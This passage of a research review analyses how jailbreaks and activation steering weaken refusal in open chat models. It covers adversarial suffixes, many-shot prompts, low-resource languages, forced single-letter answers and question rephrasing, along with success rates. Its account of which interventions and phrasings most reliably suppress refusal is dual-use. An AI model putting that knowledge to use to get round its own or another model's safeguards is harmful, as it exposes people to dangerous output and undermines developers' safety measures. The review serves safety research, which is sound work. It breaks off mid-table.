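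Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered each model with its refusal direction and with a vector for an "evil" persona, using ten prompts per vector. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and prompt.

The researchers then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, and the reconstructed prompt was usually the original one. For example, when asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, a steered Llama recommended sabotage. The nearest prompt was the same question, word for word, and without steering, Llama answered it with ordinary advice about setting goals and building a network.

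The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can reach only that many states at the first position, and steering moves the activation away from one of them. The search leaves out longer prompts, such as jailbreaks that add text before the request, which might produce a similar state at a later position.

There is also a simple geometric reason why the nearest prompt is the original. Steering at one layer turns that layer's activation r into r + v. If some other token would have given the state r + d, that state is nearer to r + v than r is only when

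v · d > ‖d‖² / 2,

so v has to point a good way towards the other token's state. A refusal vector has little reason to do that. The original stayed nearest even at high steering strengths, which suggests that the steering vectors are almost perpendicular to the differences between tokens.

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues used a known type of jailbreak that puts examples of harmful requests with compliant replies before the real request. They used between 1 and 64 examples and compared the activations on the request and the reply with the steered activations on the same text. In Llama, the attack success rate rose at 32 and 64 examples, but the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance stayed roughly flat or rose a little. They infer that this jailbreak and steering achieve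 a similar result in different ways.

That inference may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. A reply counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, and the published sample replies at 32 and 64 examples avoid those phrases without doing what the request asked. One proposes a social media programme to promote a secure network, so some of the apparent compliance may just be confusion.

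The distance is also hard to interpret, because it includes every difference between two activations, whether or not that difference affects refusal. With no examples in the prompt, the steered and natural activations at the steering layer differ only by the steering vector. Suppose that vector has length 5. A long prompt might move the activation by the full 5 along the vector, and by another 10 in directions that represent the topic and style of the examples. The activation would then be 10 from the steered state, twice the baseline, even though the prompt had produced the full change that steering makes. Measuring the shift along the steering vector separately would distinguish this case from one with no such shift. Separate studies of jailbroken models have found shifts along the refusal direction.

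In another test, Mishra and colleagues showed Llama a steered reply and told it to copy the text. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. Copying extracts nothing new from the model, so the method is no use as an attack. The result supports the claim that prompts don't recreate steered states, but it also shows that a prompt can produce the same text as a steering vector from a different state.

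### Exact and approximate reachability

Two different prompts also almost never produce the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pair in any model they tested. If the lack of an exact match meant that two runs worked differently, then adding a space to a request would change how the model processes it, and no two jailbreaks would work the same way. The lack of an exact match therefore doesn't distinguish steering from ordinary prompting.

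Suppose that an activation is a single number, that the model complies whenever this number is above 0.5, and that steering sets it to 0.5828. If prompts can produce only multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1, no prompt can produce 0.5828, but one that produces 0.58 also makes the model comply. If prompts can produce only multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 0.4, no prompt makes the model comply, so steering does something that prompts can't. The steered value is unreachable in both cases, so a theorem about exact matches isn't enough to determine which case describes a real model.

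The output of real models does seem to depend more on which region an activation falls in than on its exact position. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B of two prompts after a model's first layer and replaced the activation with A + α(B − A), raising α from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights showed hardly any jump.

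Almost every blend is a hole in the sense of the theorem, yet over most of the path the output is close to what a real prompt produces. This is good evidence that a state no prompt can reach can still be equivalent in practice to one that a prompt can reach. Gemma was an exception to this pattern, and in one model the jump was less sharp at a later layer. Sharp boundaries also mean that a prompt can come very close to a steered state and still fall on the wrong side of a boundary.

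An attacker cares about the output, not the state, and outputs are much easier to reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) calls a token reachable if some short prompt placed before a given text makes it the model's most likely next token. In three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the text's true next token at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These results show that a model can produce a wide range of outputs even when its reachable states are very sparse. They don't show that prompts can produce whatever steering can, because they cover only single tokens and a harmful reply is much longer.

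The holes exist because prompts are made of tokens, and not because the layers are unable to produce certain activations. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this by letting the input embeddings take any value. A typical layer part computes x + f(N(x)), where N rescales x so that its length stays within a fixed limit. To get a chosen output y, we need an x with

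x = y − f(N(x)).

Since N(x) is bounded, f(N(x)) is too, so the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, and that point is the x we need. Repeating this argument layer by layer shows that for any steered state, some set of input embeddings produces it exactly. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the idea by getting GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which can't have been in its training data.

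They stress that the result does not apply to prompts, whose embeddings come from a fixed list. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 15 freely chosen embeddings before a request and could not reproduce the steered reply. This does not conflict with the result, because their experiment left the request's own embeddings unchanged.

There are also more possible prompts than activations that a computer can represent. Each activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each take 32,768 bits, while a token carries about 17. Prompts longer than about 1,930 tokens therefore outnumber the representable activations, so some must share a last-token state. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes exact real numbers. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover rounding, though they got similar results with a version of Llama whose weights they had rounded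 to four bits. The count doesn't show that any prompt comes near a steered state. But if there is a large gap around steered states, the reason must be how the model arranges its activations, not a shortage of prompts.

### Straight and curved paths

Natural activations occupy only part of the activation space, and an intervention can easily leave that part by accident. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal by itself. In real models, they found that adding a difference of means, among other interventions, moves activations outside the natural range.

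Two Goodfire studies show how this affects outputs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop, because when Friday is the most likely answer, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday. The researchers then steered the activations from one day to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the averages.

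On the curve, probability passed from each day to the next. On the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the right kind of answer near the midpoint. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues computed how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
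|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path stayed about 2.8 times closer on average. The researchers also worked backwards, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days of the week, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

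Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found the same problem in Llama-3.2-1B with a quantity that has no fixed set of answers. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. They then steered from the state for a mean of 300 towards the state for a mean of 700. Steering along a straight path had made the spread much too wide by the time the mean reached 500. A path along the natural activations kept the spread closer to its original value.

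The points on these curves are also holes, because the researchers interpolated them and no prompt produces them exactly. They still lead to nearly natural outputs, while equally unreachable points on the straight line don't. Behaviour depends on whether a state lies near the region that natural activations occupy.

It is unclear whether refusal steering produces natural states. Subtracting the full difference of means moves the average activation for harmful requests exactly onto the average for harmless ones, at the layer and token where the researcher computed the means. The result may not be a natural state, because an average can be far from everything it averages, just as the centre of the weekday loop is not near any day. Refusal also has no obvious order like that of days or ages, and neither study tested refusal.

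### How to measure closeness

Mishra and colleagues leave open whether steered states come close to states that some prompt produces. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* gives strong reasons not to judge this by the distance from a steered activation to the nearest natural one. The researchers added hidden pathways, dormant on every test prompt, to four language models. They could turn these pathways off, so they knew which interventions had produced the right answer only by using them.

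They then checked whether distance from natural activations could identify those cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and never above 0.62 on any task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. The model may therefore be working abnormally even when the distance is small, and it may be working normally when the distance is large, since the shift may not affect later layers.

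Looking at the later layers worked better. The test in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* forces neurons in layers after the intervention back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, and no version of the test was reliable in every model.

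Researchers could settle the question for refusal by starting from a steered state in which the model complies with a request. They would search over prompts of any length that contain the same request for the state that, without steering, has the most similar effect on the later layers, rather than the state at the smallest distance. They would then substitute that state for the steered one and check whether the model still complied in the same way. If it did, a prompt would have reproduced the steered state closely enough to matter to an attacker. Comparing the states of two paraphrases of one request would show how much difference is normal.

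A failed search is harder to interpret, because no search can try every prompt. One can check the search by running it on targets that some prompt is known to reach, such as the activations of jailbreaks it has not seen. If it regularly found equivalents for those but not for steered states, that would be good evidence that steering produces states that prompts can't. If it failed on both, the search itself would be inadequate.

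## Measurements inside models under attack

If the theory is right, a successful jailbreak should move a model's activations at least partly along a direction that matters for refusal. To check this, researchers run a model on the same request with and without a jailbreak and compare the activations. They usually track the refusal signal, r · h, which is the component of the activation along the refusal direction. Most of the attacks they have examined lower this signal, and in the most direct causal test, raising it again stopped the attacks. Later studies make the result harder to interpret, because several directions can control refusal and a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

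### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and that ablating it changes little else. In the largest model of each family, ablation changed accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points.

This makes the direction a plausible target for attackers but doesn't show that any attack affects it. To find out, the researchers returned to Qwen 1.8B Chat and the adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that had jailbroken it. They ran 128 harmful requests in three versions: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was high for requests alone and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to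 about the level of harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues also found a likely reason why the adversarial suffix weakens the refusal signal. Eight attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, contributed most to this signal. On a plain harmful request, these heads attended mainly to the request. With the suffix attached, they attended more to the suffix and less to the request, and their contribution to the refusal signal dropped. These results come from one suffix and one model, and the researchers did not test whether the drop in the signal caused the model to comply.

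### Four attacks on three models

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) examined four outwardly different attacks. One uses the model's gradients to optimise a suffix, one has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, one evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and one uses human-written templates. They applied each attack to 400 harmful requests in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

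For each attack A, they kept the requests x whose altered version A(x) succeeded, and computed the mean shift

s = (mean of h(A(x))) − (mean of h(x))

at the last token of the user's turn, separately for each layer. They then measured the cosine between s and −r, where r is the refusal direction. As a baseline, they replaced r with the difference between two random halves of the instructions they had used to compute it. The shifts for all four attacks aligned with −r much better than with the baseline, in all three models and in all but the earliest layers.

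That baseline is easy to beat. Any attack that works should overlap somewhat with −r, since r is roughly the difference between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. The random halves also don't control for the effect of adding text to a request, whereas the random suffixes in Qwen did.

Averaging can make the overlap look larger than it is for any one jailbreak. Suppose that each of 100 jailbreaks moves the activation by 1 along −r and by 3 in its own direction, and that these 100 directions are perpendicular to r and to each other. Each shift has a cosine of only 0.32 with −r. In the average, the individual parts shrink to a combined length of 0.3, and the cosine rises to 0.96. If 20 of the jailbreaks didn't lower the refusal signal at all, the cosine would still be 0.94, so a minority that worked in some other way would not be noticeable in the average.

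Keeping only the successful attacks also hides whether failed attacks lower the refusal signal just as much. If they do, the drop can't explain why some attacks succeed and others fail. Some of the averages may come from very few prompts. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, the genetic algorithm succeeded on about 2% of 400 requests to Llama, or roughly eight. Llama complied with about 10% of the requests without an attack, so it might have complied with some of those eight anyway.

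### Restoring the refusal signal

To test for causation, Yu and colleagues took the successful jailbreaks and reset the refusal signal to its normal value while the model ran:

h′ = h − (r · h) r + m r,

where r has length one and m is the average signal for the original harmful requests. Take r = (1, 0), and suppose that a jailbreak moves the activation from (3, 4) to (0.5, 7). With m = 3, restoration gives (3, 7). The refusal signal is back to normal, and everything else that the jailbreak changed stays changed.

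Restoring the refusal signal cut the success rates of all four attacks so sharply that Yu and colleagues describe the attacks as effectively disabled. This suggests that the drop in the signal was necessary for these attacks to succeed. It is much stronger evidence than the high cosine, which shows only that the signal fell while thousands of other numbers also changed. Restoration would have done almost nothing if an attack had left the signal near its normal value and worked by another route. If the signal had fallen only as a side effect, raising it again might not have brought refusal back.

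Restoration may instead work by making a model refuse everything, since a push along the same direction can make a model refuse to discuss yoga. Yu and colleagues report little change on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than one point in each model, and scores for open-ended conversation fell slightly in two models and rose in the third. But they describe the intervention in this check both as restoration and as ablation, which pushes the other way, so it is unclear how much the check rules out. A better control would restore the signal on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

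A drop in the signal is often, but not always, sufficient to produce a harmful answer. Replacing the signal with its average on harmless requests, without changing the prompt, succeeded 53% of the time in Llama, 86% in Mistral and 93% in Gemma, a higher rate in each model than any of the four attacks achieved. But almost half of the attempts in Llama still failed, so the refusal signal is not the only thing that prevents harmful answers, even to direct requests.

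Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations, which is part of their case for using it in training. They compared it with 99 random directions, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked among the most damaging. This test is weak because, in 4,096 dimensions, even the best of 99 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the true worst direction. For small changes, a direction with a cosine of 0.1 would usually do more damage than any of the 99 and still be far from the worst.

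Restoration also does not work against every attack. Steering along the refusal direction never brought refusal back against the jailbreak, described earlier, that supplies the opening of the model's reply. Timing may explain the difference. The four attacks in the restoration test alter the request, so they act before the reply begins, whereas this jailbreak fixes how the reply begins.

### Cones of refusal directions

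Until 2025, most of this work assumed one refusal direction per model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others with gradient descent. They required that adding a direction make the model refuse harmless requests, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful ones without changing its replies to harmless ones. Many directions met these conditions, and they formed cones. A cone contains every combination

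λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with each λ at least zero,

of a few perpendicular directions b. In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane, and any arrow within it controls refusal.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The number of dimensions depends on how well each direction is expected to work. When they sampled 256 directions from each cone, more of them performed poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

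Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, yet ablating either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore looked for pairs in which ablating one direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction ablated raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more gave a higher rate than ablating the standard direction alone.

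Gradient descent can find directions that a model never uses on real inputs, as the debate over Hewitt's vectors showed. Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this by optimising adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly reduced activation along that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did. The intervention identified a weakness, and a search over prompts then reached it. This is good but not conclusive evidence for a shared direction. The search also rewarded suffixes that made a compliant reply more likely, so some of the successes may have come through the standard direction.

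Restoring the standard refusal direction alone stopped all four attacks in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, which is puzzling if refusal has several independent directions. Common attacks may mostly lower the standard direction because it is the easiest to reach, or restoring it at many layers may also revive other directions that depend on it. Restoring each independent direction separately, on the same jailbreaks, would help decide between these explanations.

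### Recognising harm without refusing

Yu and colleagues treat the refusal signal as a measure of how harmful a request looks to the model, and infer that attacks work by making requests look harmless. But in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that harmfulness and refusal are distinct. They measured activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, which ends with fixed text added by the chat software. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The model appears to represent harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later.

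Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise found that a model's decision to respond and its judgement of whether a request is safe lie along nearly perpendicular directions.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task that would tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to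 "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have pushed both answers towards "Certainly". It seems instead to favour words used in refusals, even when answering "No" means saying that a harmful request is harmless.

Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that in Qwen2, a classifier based on harmfulness detected 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, so the model still represented many of these requests as harmful. The difference between the two signals may also explain an apparent conflict that Arditi and colleagues noticed. They found that their adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues had earlier found that such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

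The refusal direction may not be specific to safety. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals of questions that a model can't answer, such as one about a fictional person. They wrote 213 sets of matched questions, each with answerable versions for comparison, and computed a direction for each kind of refusal. At the best-matching layer, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A jailbreak that lowers the refusal signal may therefore be weakening a general tendency to decline, not just the tendency to decline for safety reasons.

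### Whether different attacks use different routes

Attacks that all lower the refusal signal can do so for different reasons. *HARC* (2026) plots jailbroken prompts on two axes, harmfulness and refusal, and finds that different classes of attack occupy different regions. Before the model writes anything, some attacks suppress the refusal direction and others suppress the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness signal returns once the reply is under way.

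Restoring the refusal signal can't show how an attack kept it low. If an attack keeps the signal low by making a request look harmless, setting the signal to its normal value would still produce a refusal, even though the fault lies earlier in the computation. The experiment by Yu and colleagues is therefore compatible with attacks that keep the signal low in quite different ways.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) computes a vector for each type of jailbreak, as the average difference in activations between requests with and without it. Steering with one type's vector reduced the success of other types, which suggests that the types have something in common. The paper also tests a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance might spoil a jailbreak. But a vector that stops several attacks may only be restoring the refusal signal that all of them lower, so this result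 doesn't show that they lower it in the same way.

The clearest evidence that models fail in different ways comes from harmful requests in languages other than English. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate was about 8% in languages with plenty of training data and over 70% in those with little. They also trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, in all but the languages with the least data. In some of the languages where the probes scored this well, the models still usually complied. They represented the harm, but the activation did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In a few of the languages with the least data, the probes approached chance in the later layers,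 so the representation of harm itself had broken down.

Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and failed to trigger it. They describe a mechanism that receives too little input, which differs from what adversarial suffixes seem to do to it. But across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in two models and with a stronger one in the third. The internal measurements cover plain translation, so the separate mechanisms they propose for mixed-language and transliterated requests rest mainly on the models' outputs. They also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which probably exaggerates how much useful help the models gave.

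### Changes of format and phrasing

Two papers from November 2026 examine how changing the form of a request, without any optimised text, can make a model stop refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares questions from a standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which call for a single letter, with open-ended versions of the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused to give a letter, even for questions it usually refused to answer in words.

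For those questions, the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and about 0.04 in the multiple-choice form. Benign prompts scored 0.03 and a set of clearly harmful prompts scored 0.34. In the open-ended form, the probability of a word that begins a refusal rose gradually over many layers. In the multiple-choice form, the model selected a letter within a few middle layers and the refusal never developed. The instruction to reply with only a letter caused most of the change, while describing the task as multiple choice had much less effect.

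Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. So there is some competition, but disabling the heads restored only a small part of the refusal, and almost none in Qwen3 8B. Much of the remaining drop in refusal may have a simpler cause. A single letter reveals less than an explanation does, so asking for one may trigger less refusal in the first place. The refusal signal would then be low without anything having suppressed it.

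Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, studied requests to present an objectionable claim as a statement, as a question, or as a question followed by an affirmation. In 108 matched sets, an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. Adding the affirmation raised the refusal rate, but not to the level for statements, even though an affirmed question endorses the claim just as a statement does.

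The refusal signal followed the same pattern. In 105 further samples, asking a question instead of making a statement usually lowered the signal, and adding the affirmation recovered 63% of the drop. Xu and colleagues then examined 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but not the question or the affirmed question. Replacing the activations of the affirmed question with those of the statement restored refusal in 12 of them. This shows little beyond the presence of the information at the layer and tokens they chose, because the replacement gives the model the activations that had led it to refuse.

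A more informative test split the difference between the two sets of activations into two parts. The part along the original shift from statement to question restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases, and the remainder restored it in none. With the refusal direction removed, the first part restored refusal in only one case. Despite the paper's title, these results mostly support the importance of the refusal direction. The affirmation restored the endorsement, but the refusal signal stayed too low for the model to refuse.

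The correction that worked on affirmed questions had no effect on plain questions, which started with a lower refusal signal. A threshold would explain this. Suppose the model refuses when the signal exceeds 5, and the statement scores 6, the affirmed question 4.5 and the plain question 2. Adding 1.5 raises the affirmed question to 6 but the plain question only to 3.5. When Xu and colleagues added the missing amount along the refusal direction, refusal returned in 11 of the 13 plain questions, compared with one when they used a random direction.

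Xu and colleagues tried to make a general correction by averaging over cases. The effective part of the difference worked in 11 of 13 cases when they computed it for each case separately, but its average over those cases worked in only 2 of 15 new ones. The average of the whole difference worked in 11 of the 15. They point out that the two averages also differ in size, which may explain some of the gap. The cases are few and were all chosen because the model had behaved inconsistently on them, so these figures don't show how often the effect occurs. They do show that a component can be decisive in individual prompts and nearly useless once averaged, which the mean shifts of Yu and colleagues can't rule out.

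### Shared directions and different states

An attack can lower the refusal signal as much as steering does and still leave the model in a different state. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the shift from statement to question had a cosine of about −0.6 with the refusal direction in the later layers, so that direction accounted for only about 36% of the shift's squared length. Even this figure may be too high, because they computed the refusal direction from statements and questions that the model had refused or accepted. The model refused statements more often, so the direction probably includes some of the difference between the two forms.

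*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can separate jailbreaks from benign prompts using the internal representations of several model families. Jailbreaks therefore don't turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one, even when the refusal signal looks the same for both. This alone is little evidence of how jailbreaks work, because a difference that a classifier can detect need not affect the model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues could distinguish their three forms almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, long before the activations predicted refusal. In the in-context test by Mishra and colleagues, activations moved away from the steered ones as the jailbreak grew longer, which is also consistent with jailbreaks and steering sharing a direction but not producing the same internal state.

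Nearly all the measurements under attack come from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters; the largest is the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Commercial systems usually allow outsiders only black-box access. Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-image-2 on 300 requests that had been blocked at least once as direct statements. It produced images for 43.3% of them when they were phrased as affirmed questions and 16.3% when they were phrased as direct statements. Xu and colleagues could not tell whether the model itself or a separate filter had blocked the rest, so they could not check whether the same direction was involved.

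## Experiments that steer models and measure the loss of safety

If jailbreaks work partly by shifting activations along directions that matter for refusal, then shifting activations directly should also be able to weaken refusal, even by accident. Several 2026 audits tested this by steering open chat models, often for a harmless purpose such as tidier formatting, and counting how often the models then complied with harmful requests. Compliance usually rose, especially when the audits combined steering with a jailbreak. The cause is harder to establish, because the refusal direction predicts much of the effect of purposeful steering, but random vectors, which hardly overlap with that direction, also raise compliance.

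### Random vectors and harmless features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models with 1,000 random vectors. They gave each vector a length proportional to that of a typical activation and added it while a model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With a random vector, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The paper's headline range of 1% to 13% reflects how much the rate varies. In Llama, the rate was 13% for requests about fraud, the highest of ten categories, and 0.1% for two other categories.

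Developers often steer models with features from a sparse autoencoder, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 of those in Llama. The average was again 4.6%, although they added the features at a different depth from the random vectors. When they matched the conditions on a single request, features raised compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The most damaging features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" or modal verbs expressing possibility. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests. Success in one category of harm also poorly predicted success in another, so a developer can't screen features with a few test prompts.

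The paper also stresses that 817 of the 1,000 features broke at least one request. This adds little information beyond the average. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of breaking each of 100 requests, about 990 would break at least one. The lower observed count suggests that the damage is concentrated in some features.

*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 12 open models. The researchers added random noise with the same mean and spread as the activation, which makes the noise as long as the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, noise at the most vulnerable layer raised the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply from 18% to 42%. Two other draws of noise gave 56% and 65% at the most vulnerable layer, so the direction of the noise matters. The request matters too, because requests that drew a harmful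 reply with noise at one layer tended to do so at many others. The paper's headline figure for this model is 92%, but it counts every request that drew a harmful reply with noise at any one of some 30 layers, and that many tries would produce a high figure even if most of them failed.

Vectors that researchers design as attacks can be several times as effective as random ones, though not in every model.

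### Steering for a purpose

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models as a developer might to make a product more useful. They computed one vector to make models more compliant, using only harmless instructions paired with refusing and accepting replies. They computed another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. In Llama-3 8B, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector was meant only to change the output format, but it raised compliance with harmful requests in Llama-2 7B from 0% to 11.5%.

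The same study reports attack success rates above 80%, but these combine steering with an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the request. Against Llama-2, the jailbreak alone succeeded 77% of the time. The compliance vector raised this to 95% and the JSON vector to about 89%. With two other automated jailbreaks, the JSON vector raised success from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%. Xiong and colleagues used only 50 requests for those tests, so the differences amount to two and three requests and could be due to chance.

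It is also unclear whether steering itself causes the JSON result. Epifantsev and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to reply with a single letter can suppress refusal, so a vector that makes a model write JSON may have the same effect as an instruction to write JSON. Comparing the two on the same harmful requests would show whether steering adds anything beyond the effect of the instruction.

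*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for a wider range of behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each was tested with and without two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the vector and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes occurred when a template was used. Without one, the change was typically under 15 points. One exception was Qwen2.5 14B, which complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a template to the steering raised compliance to 80%.

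The effect of steering towards a behaviour was hard to predict from the behaviour's meaning. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them less successful. Steering against LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that steering sycophancy up or down had little consistent effect on refusal of direct requests. This is compatible with the jailbreak result if sycophancy matters mainly when a prompt pressures the model to comply.

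The remaining audit, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to correct over-refusal, the tendency to reject innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It compared five steering methods in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the versions reported here, the researchers adapted each method and chose its steering strength to preserve refusal of harmful requests. Most methods reduced over-refusal and left refusals of plain harmful requests nearly intact. The researchers then put 25 known jailbreaks in front of 100 harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score on these prompts was 55% without steering and 19 to 30 points lower with it, depending on the method. The paper describes this as a drop of 35% to 55%, relative to the score without steering.

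### Whether steering and jailbreaks share a safety margin

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal is above 5, and a harmful request produces a signal of 8. A weak jailbreak that lowers the signal by 2 fails, and so does steering that lowers it by 2. Together they bring it to 4, and the model complies. Xiong and colleagues call the distance to the threshold the safety margin. If steering and jailbreaks both reduce the same margin, testing a steered model without jailbreaks can miss most of the damage, because the model still has some margin left. If they work separately, combining them should add little beyond what each achieves alone.

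The over-refusal study makes it possible to check this, because its jailbreaks were fixed texts that couldn't adapt to the steered model. Let j be the harm rate with a jailbreak and no steering, and let s be the share of refusals that steering alone turns into harmful replies. If the two work independently, the combined rate should be

1 − (1 − j)(1 − s).

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a difference of means raised the harm rate on plain requests from 3% to 7%, so s is 4/97, or about 4%. With j at 45%, the formula gives 47%, but the actual rate was 73%.

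| Model | Plain request | Plain, steered | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, steered | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
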